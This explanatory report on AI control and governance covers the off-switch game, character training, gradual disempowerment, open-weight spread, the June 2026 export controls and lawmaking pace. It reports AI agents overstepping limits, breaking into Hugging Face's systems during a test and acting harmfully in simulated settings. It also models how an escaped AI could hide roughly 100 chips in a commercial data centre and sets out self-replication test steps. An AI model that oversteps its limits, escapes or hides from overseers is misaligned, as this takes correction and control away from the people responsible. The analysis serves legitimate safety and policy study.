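These incidents fit part of Omohundro's prediction quite well. Systems with a narrow goal broke into other people's computers because doing so might help them achieve it. This didn't require any hatred of people or wish for freedom. But the investigators didn't find a long-term plan for survival or power. The OpenAI agents' goal was to do well in a test, which is much less ambitious than what Bostrom feared.

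The evidence is mixed on whether a superior mind would escape any framework. If present systems can get past real barriers, nobody should expect similar barriers to hold a superintelligence. But willingness to ignore limits didn't always rise with ability. The unreleased research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, and it stopped when it understood what it was doing. That may have been partly luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode. In one recreation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the setting was simulated. They were right this time, so nobody can be sure what they would have done in a real setting.

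### Giving AI less reason to resist

Since barriers are unlikely to hold a superintelligence that tries to get past them, much of the hope for control lies in building AI that won't try. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that people might not need a superintelligent agent. They could build many separate services, each doing one kind of job with limited time and resources and then stopping. One service might translate documents and another design engines. Others could do AI research, so even the self-improvement loop would be a set of tools people used, rather than a single machine improving itself for its own purposes.

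A translation service that stops when it finishes its page has little use for money or for staying switched on, so this plan avoids the first step of Bostrom's argument. Chalmers thought such limited systems could be a useful start but would probably not last, because someone would eventually build machines with their own goals.

As Chalmers expected, companies now sell agents that choose their own steps and work for hours, because customers find them more useful than tools that need constant direction. The Hugging Face incident also showed that the boundary is hard to draw. Each agent had a narrow task but broad abilities, and it could decide for itself how to use them. To keep the benefits of Drexler's plan, developers would have to limit how a system does its task as well as the task itself. They could still set those limits for the most dangerous work, even if agents did everything else.

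In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and learn about them from how people behave. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as useful information, because the person might know something that it doesn't.

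*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, worked this out mathematically. In a simplified version, a machine is considering an action that will be worth +10 to its user if it has understood the user's wishes and −10 if it hasn't. It believes that it has understood them with probability p. If it acts without waiting for approval, the expected value is:

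10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the machine waits, a user who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If a good action is worth 10 and p is the probability that the action is good, waiting has an expected value of 10p. That is higher than the expected value of acting without waiting whenever p is below 1, so a machine with any doubt should leave the off switch alone.

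Real users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10(p − e), which beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p. The machine should therefore wait only if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. Suppose the user is wrong 10% of the time. A machine that is 60% sure expects 5 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it waits. A machine that is 95% sure expects 8.5 from waiting and 9 from acting, so it acts.

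This is a serious problem for controlling a superintelligence, which might well understand people's wishes better than they do. If its confidence were justified, its users might be happy with the results, but they would no longer be in charge. If it were overconfident, they would have lost their chance to correct it. Russell's approach works best while machines are unsure what people want. Once they are sure, they would need another reason to accept correction, such as valuing people's right to decide. It is also unclear how developers could give a language model the right kind of uncertainty, since they don't write its goals directly.

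People can try to train an AI to have a good character. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though the training had been about other people's choices. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behaved well.

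By contrast, training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. It seems to have learned how to handle that type of question without becoming more trustworthy in general. This matters for control because people can't train a superintelligence on every situation it might face. If models can learn the reasons behind good behaviour, as the other results suggest, they may behave well in situations nobody foresaw.

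People may also fail to set such limits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The September assessment partly supports both views. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that researchers had kept out of the training, but the company's checks before release had not indicated that misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's was possible.

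Character training is the only one of these approaches that the leading companies already use on their most capable models, and it has produced measurable improvements. Those results are somewhat encouraging, but nobody has shown that the improvements would survive in a system that could outthink its trainers.

### Handing over control without any escape

The passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe could happen without any AI system breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less and have less reason to consider their wishes.

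A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would depend less on taxing wages, and might then listen less to workers. Some governments that rely on oil revenue already have this problem. Each institution could also weaken the protections in the others. For example, wealthy AI-run companies could pay for political campaigns that make the companies harder to regulate.

This argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Russell's cooperative machine might not prevent the outcome either, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The remaining danger would come from what owners wanted and what competition forced them to do.

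Voters and governments might still notice and respond. People could use capable AI advisers to defend their own interests, and they already reserve some decisions, such as criminal verdicts, for humans. Some of the power that people seem to lose to AI might instead go to the few people who own it. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because it would go against strong economic pressure and the people resisting would be losing influence at the same time.

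People can delegate decisions to an AI without losing control, as long as they can take those decisions back. Passengers let an autopilot fly the plane, but a pilot can switch it off and land. Delegation becomes dangerous when nobody remembers how to do the job, or when stopping the machine would be so disruptive that nobody dares to do it.

AI leaders argued about this openly in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. The three companies are competitors,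 so none is a neutral judge of the others' intentions.

Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

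Amodei's distinction is clear for one car but less clear for a government that gives AI thousands of separate tasks, from assessing taxes to drafting laws, and has an official approve each result. If the officials can't judge the results and couldn't keep up without AI, it could be governing in practice even though no one decided that it should.

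## Could advanced AI slip out of the reach of national governments?

Even if people find limits that a capable AI would respect, each government can enforce them only on the companies and machines under its authority. When people say that AI will "transcend borders", they can mean three different things:

- The technology spreads to every country, whatever any one government decides.
- An AI system runs somewhere that no state can stop it.
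- AI becomes a power that states have to bargain with.

Only the spread is plainly happening already.

### How fast the technology spreads

The strongest AI models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Open-weight models of similar ability appear some months later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay using a common index of test scores. For each major open-weight model, he calculated the time between the release of its weights and the day a publicly available closed model first scored as well.

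| Open-weight model, in order of release | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December 2026, when it was 93 days behind, and probably further behind the companies' unreleased models.

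In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in late 2026. That doesn't support one technology executive's claim, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon vanish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

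Measuring a lead in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before, but that "the months are denser now". In the 17-month accelerating loop worked out earlier, software quality doubles less than once in the first three months. In the last three, it doubles almost four times, roughly a 14-fold improvement. A follower who stayed three months behind would therefore fall much further behind in ability. An intelligence explosion might concentrate the best AI in one or two places, at least until the leaders' progress slowed.

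Test scores probably also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, deliberately or not.

Governments worry most about hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate that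 GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models.

It isn't clear that hacking ability spreads more slowly than other abilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but overall it matched only one from December 2025.

A gap of a few months is still useful. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards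 did little to impede its own tests of open models.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. A government that wants to stop an ability from spreading therefore has to act before publication. If the developer is abroad, it has to persuade another government to act.

### Copying by distillation

US officials say that Chinese companies have kept up partly by distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This takes only ordinary access to the stronger model, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six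 Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said the government saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

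Public information about Kimi K3 fits the second view better. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, said that distillation alone could not explain how good the model was, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. His statement is more credible because his employer has good reason to complain about copying. Mowshowitz thought distillation clearly explained some of the model's quality, but nowhere near all of it. With 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3 was the largest open model up to that time, and he thought its size explained many of its gains.

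Governments' options for slowing the spread of advanced AI depend partly on how much distillation contributes to it. If distillation were the main cause, leading companies could slow the spread by keeping their best models for internal use, since followers would have nothing recent to copy. If followers rely mostly on their own research and chips, blocking distillation would only delay them somewhat.

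### A copy still needs chips

Copying a model is much easier than running it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they would fit on a portable drive. But Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration of at least 64 specialised chips for serving the model. Mozilla describes this as open but not runnable by most people who have it. In its comparison, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below.

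However, the amount of hardware needed for a given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. If that trend holds, people could run a new ability at home about a year after it first appears in a data centre. Anyone who wants to run the newest models, or a great many copies, will need a data centre for longer.

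Most AI chips are in the United States and China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China had 15%, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, Satariano and Mozur reported in the New York Times' *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025). The US and Chinese governments therefore have territorial power over most of the world's AI, while most other governments have almost none.

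Suppose an AI system escaped and got hold of one ten-thousandth of a leading developer's compute. If the developer could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, the escaped system could run about 2,000. That is a workforce on the scale of a leading AI company's today, and it could do a lot of damage, but it would compete poorly in an intelligence explosion. In the growth equation, with λ at 0.7, a workforce 10,000 times smaller improves the same software about 630 times more slowly (10,000^0.7). With a higher λ, the escaped system would fall behind even faster.

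An escaped copy might be hard to find. If the developer had a million chips, the copy would have 100, not many more than Mozilla lists for running Kimi K3. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the copy's chips would draw 200 kilowatts. An inspector could easily miss them among the tens of thousands of chips in a commercial data centre, especially if somebody was paying the bill. To rival its developer, the copy would need buildings and a power supply that are much harder to hide. States would therefore probably find it easier to keep an escaped system small than to get rid of it.

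An AI system would need several skills to replicate itself without human help. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced *RepliBench*, a set of tests for these skills. They cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen one try to replicate unprompted.

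The tests mostly check the steps of an escape separately, so a system that scores 60% wouldn't necessarily escape in 60% of its attempts. If an escape took four steps and the system succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert someone.

These results are a year old, and AI has become much better at hacking since then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A system that runs on public weights can also skip one of the steps, because it can download the weights instead of stealing them from a guarded data centre.

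The chips are always on some state's territory, but that doesn't guarantee that the state will act. It might not notice the system, or might lack people who know what to look for. It might also want the system to keep running, perhaps for use against a rival. And a US court can't order a data centre in Shanghai to delete Kimi K3.1 Pro. So a system could run in an ordinary building and still be out of reach of every government that wanted to stop it.

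### The export controls of June 2026

Whether AI becomes a power that states must bargain with depends partly on how firmly states can control the companies that run it. The US government exercised such control in June 2026, when it used export law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public.

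According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

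The government imposed export controls after a trusted partner told it of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The order gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

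On 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, 18 days after imposing them. In return, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The settlement covered only these two models, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the government could threaten any company's next model in the same way.

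Export law usually covers sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says the Commerce Department treated merely giving someone access to a model as an export for the first time. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over items that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the government could legally dictate who uses an AI system, and the settlement did not resolve them.

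The government may not always need an order to restrict access to a model. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the normal process.

These events are strong evidence that advanced AI is not yet beyond the reach of states. One government made two of the world's most capable models unavailable everywhere within hours. But it did this by ordering a company that was in its own territory, controlled the only legitimate copies, and chose to obey. The same order would have achieved little against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

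### Countries that only use AI

The same events showed how little control most governments outside the United States have. Customers in France or Kenya lost access because of a dispute between an American company and the American government, and their own governments had no say in how it ended. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

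A country that hosts a frontier developer can test models before release, inspect the company's internal deployment if its laws allow, and order the company to stop. A country that only buys access can regulate how people use AI at home or ban a product. It has no direct authority over how a foreign company trains its next model, and it can't guarantee that it will keep access to the current one. Its strongest threat is refusing to buy, but doing so would also hurt its own businesses and public services. A large market such as the European Union can still influence foreign companies because they want its customers.

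Open-weight models offer such countries some protection because nobody can withdraw them, which is also why they worry security agencies. A government that runs an open model on chips in its own territory doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it. According to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. In mid-2025, however, closed models earned 96% of the revenue there. If the US government cuts off foreign customers more often, it may drive them towards open-weight models, which it can't withdraw.

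### Bargaining with companies and machines

States already bargain with AI companies. Before the June order, Anthropic had tried to stop the US government from using its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to Mondaq, and the government had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides were in court over the designation that summer. A company that can refuse a government something it wants for its armed forces has bargaining power. But in June the government had the stronger position, because it could stop Anthropic from selling its best products and Anthropic could do nothing comparable.

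An AI system that bargained on its own behalf would need something states wanted and a way to survive if they refused its terms. Survival would be difficult as long as states control the buildings and power stations it depends on. In June, the director of the CIA compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have made some states much stronger than others without becoming powers themselves, and AI could do the same for the countries that host it. The comparison is weaker for AI agents that can make plans and act on them, because no weapon could do that.

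AI could still gain that kind of power if people depended on it too much to switch it off, as in the passive loss of control described earlier. Control over the chips would then be of little use to a government. In June, people were not that dependent. Anthropic's older models kept working, customers could turn to its competitors, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days.

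## Can lawmaking keep up with AI progress?

In June the US government made two of Anthropic's models unavailable within hours, because officials could use an existing export law. A new law usually takes months or years to write and pass, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

### Two speeds

The EU's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. If it doubled every four months, which is close to its recent pace, it would double nearly ten times in 39 months. If it doubled every seven months, which is nearer the actual pace while the EU was working on the Act, it would double five or six times.

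In the United States, three members of Congress have published a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At the faster pace, AI time horizons would double 4.5 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 23. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, so the same growth would bring it to more than 360 hours, or about nine working weeks.

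| Stage of lawmaking | Time | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 860-fold | 48-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, wait before most measures start | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to start | about 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| California's SB 53, from signature to start | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
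| US FRONTIER Act, from first draft to formal introduction | 7 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |

These factors don't measure how much society changes. METR's tasks are mostly software jobs with clear instructions, and a system that can finish nine-week programming jobs half the time doesn't change hospitals or courts 23 times as much. The effects could sometimes grow by more than these factors, since a small gain in hacking ability might be enough to break into previously safe systems. Many laws also don't depend on how capable AI is. For example, a duty to report accidents makes sense for both weak and strong systems.

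Laws that describe the technology in detail are more likely to fall behind. The EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled to modify" the proposal before it passed to cover models that generate text and images. Legislators have since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months from the original date of August 2026. The development partnership eTrade for all takes the delay as a sign of a gap between regulators' ambitions and their capacity.

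Congress can introduce AI legislation quickly but still be slow to pass it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and introduced its main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it up. None of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

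Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI would have outperformed every team of human researchers for at least six months.

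### What is law and what is only proposed

No US federal law yet regulates frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares most of them in detail, and *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) lists when the state laws take effect.

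| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents; a code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
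| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state |
| Illinois law | Audits start in 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Hire an outside auditor and set up oversight by the board |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Proposals in Congress | Nothing yet |

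The White House accord is the quickest of these to take effect. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to control what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. They later set themselves a deadline of 31 December, three months after the signing, to hire the auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

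But the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. It is a one-page voluntary agreement, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The three proposals in Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

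The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

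California might act first. In November, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations.

### Work that regulators cannot see

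An emergency power to stop a dangerous model is of little use if officials don't know the model exists. Regulators hear about a public model from its users, outside researchers and journalists. They get no such reports about models deployed only inside a company, where a self-improvement loop would start. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and research systems that can change code and launch training runs.

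Researchers have found three gaps in the rules. The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could argue that a model helping to train its successor was still part of an experiment. In the EU, putting an AI system into service for a company's own use probably counts, though nobody has tested that reading.

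The second gap is timing. Every three months, large developers have to send California a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their systems, and New York will require the same. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system might be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose. In the accelerating loop worked out earlier, the third doubling of software quality took 2.6 months, so one reporting period could contain more than one doubling.

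Finally, regulators lack information. California's regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries. New York's register will list the companies developing frontier models but not what those companies are running. The EU requires its most detailed reports only when a company puts a model on the market. An earlier federal proposal would have let officials demand code and weights, but only if they already knew whom to ask. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at the plants.

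These gaps matter for security as well as safety. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research have insider access to a company's most sensitive code and models, so someone who took over one of these systems could secretly influence how the company built later ones.

The clearest public evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from METR's study of Anthropic. The study depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because no law obliged the company to give METR access. The SAFE AI Act would close much of this legal gap, but its evaluators would probably not arrive until after the 18-month wait.

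### The case that there will be too little time

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and that human institutions would struggle to cope. They ask readers to imagine the technological and political changes of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier choice.

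Their case for such a speed-up starts from the amount of research AI could do. The number of chips for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running it about tenfold. Together, these trends could make the AI workforce grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. If AI and people each did half of all research at the start of a year, total effort would be about 13 times as large by the end. Technology would advance by less, because many experiments are slow and good ideas get harder to find.

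People and institutions would not speed up to match AI progress. Elections would not become more frequent, and officials would still need sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Superintelligent advisers could help, but some problems would arise before they were available. For instance, an agreement to share power might be possible only while nobody knew who would end up with it.

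Chan and colleagues add that threats could speed up more than defences. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the US didn't authorise it until December, so even instant design would have made the vaccine available only a few days sooner.

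Hacking is different because an AI system can write a fix as fast as another can write an attack, though somebody still has to install the fix. Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Attackers also face physical delays, which is the best reply to the argument that governments will have too little time. Somebody who wanted to release a virus would have to make it in a laboratory first. Governments can prepare for such threats without knowing which will come first, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories now. The argument about too little time is most convincing where an attack needs few physical steps and a defence needs many.

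### The case that the effects will come slowly

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case on the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can remain in control of it. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from three later steps. Companies have to turn the methods into useful products, people have to start using those products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, rules and caution slow adoption further. So even if AI's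 abilities double every few months, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its main economic and social effects to take decades.

If they are right, governments have more time than the doublings suggest. A hospital that has not yet bought an AI system doesn't need a new law each time a laboratory announces a new system. The EU's 16-month delay would also be less worrying, because the postponed rules cover AI use in areas where adoption should be slow.

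The strongest objection is that a self-improvement loop wouldn't depend on wide adoption. AI companies can use a new model to help develop the next one straight away, as Anthropic already does with Claude. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either.

Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the disagreement in a November 2025 joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, but that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, but they still disagreed about how likely one was.

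This suggests different timetables for different laws. Legislators probably have time to learn from experience when they write rules for schools, banks or hospitals. Rules for what happens inside a few AI companies are more urgent, because those companies may put a new AI ability to use within days.

### Rules written before anyone needs them

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. Legislators would debate these powers now, while they have time, and officials would use them only if measurements showed a need.

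The first step would be for companies to report standard information to the government and to outside auditors. This could include how much of their research AI does, how quickly algorithmic efficiency is rising and how they decide to give an internal system more freedom. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help, so companies might be able to report daily instead of quarterly. But someone would then have to check that the AI was reporting honestly.

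Auditors inside the company could do some of that checking, but they might not be able to change what the company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor who finds a fault needs a regulator who can order the company to fix it.

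The regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a requirement to test models before release would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every new frontier model. It suggests that, because there are only about five leading companies, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

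Choosing a measurement to trigger stronger rules would be hard. Suppose a law applied once AI had doubled the pace of a company's progress. METR's range for Anthropic runs from well below that threshold to well above it, so the company and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the law applied. METR's study took about 11 weeks, almost as long as the third doubling in the accelerating loop. Companies would also have a reason to choose tests that made their progress look slower.

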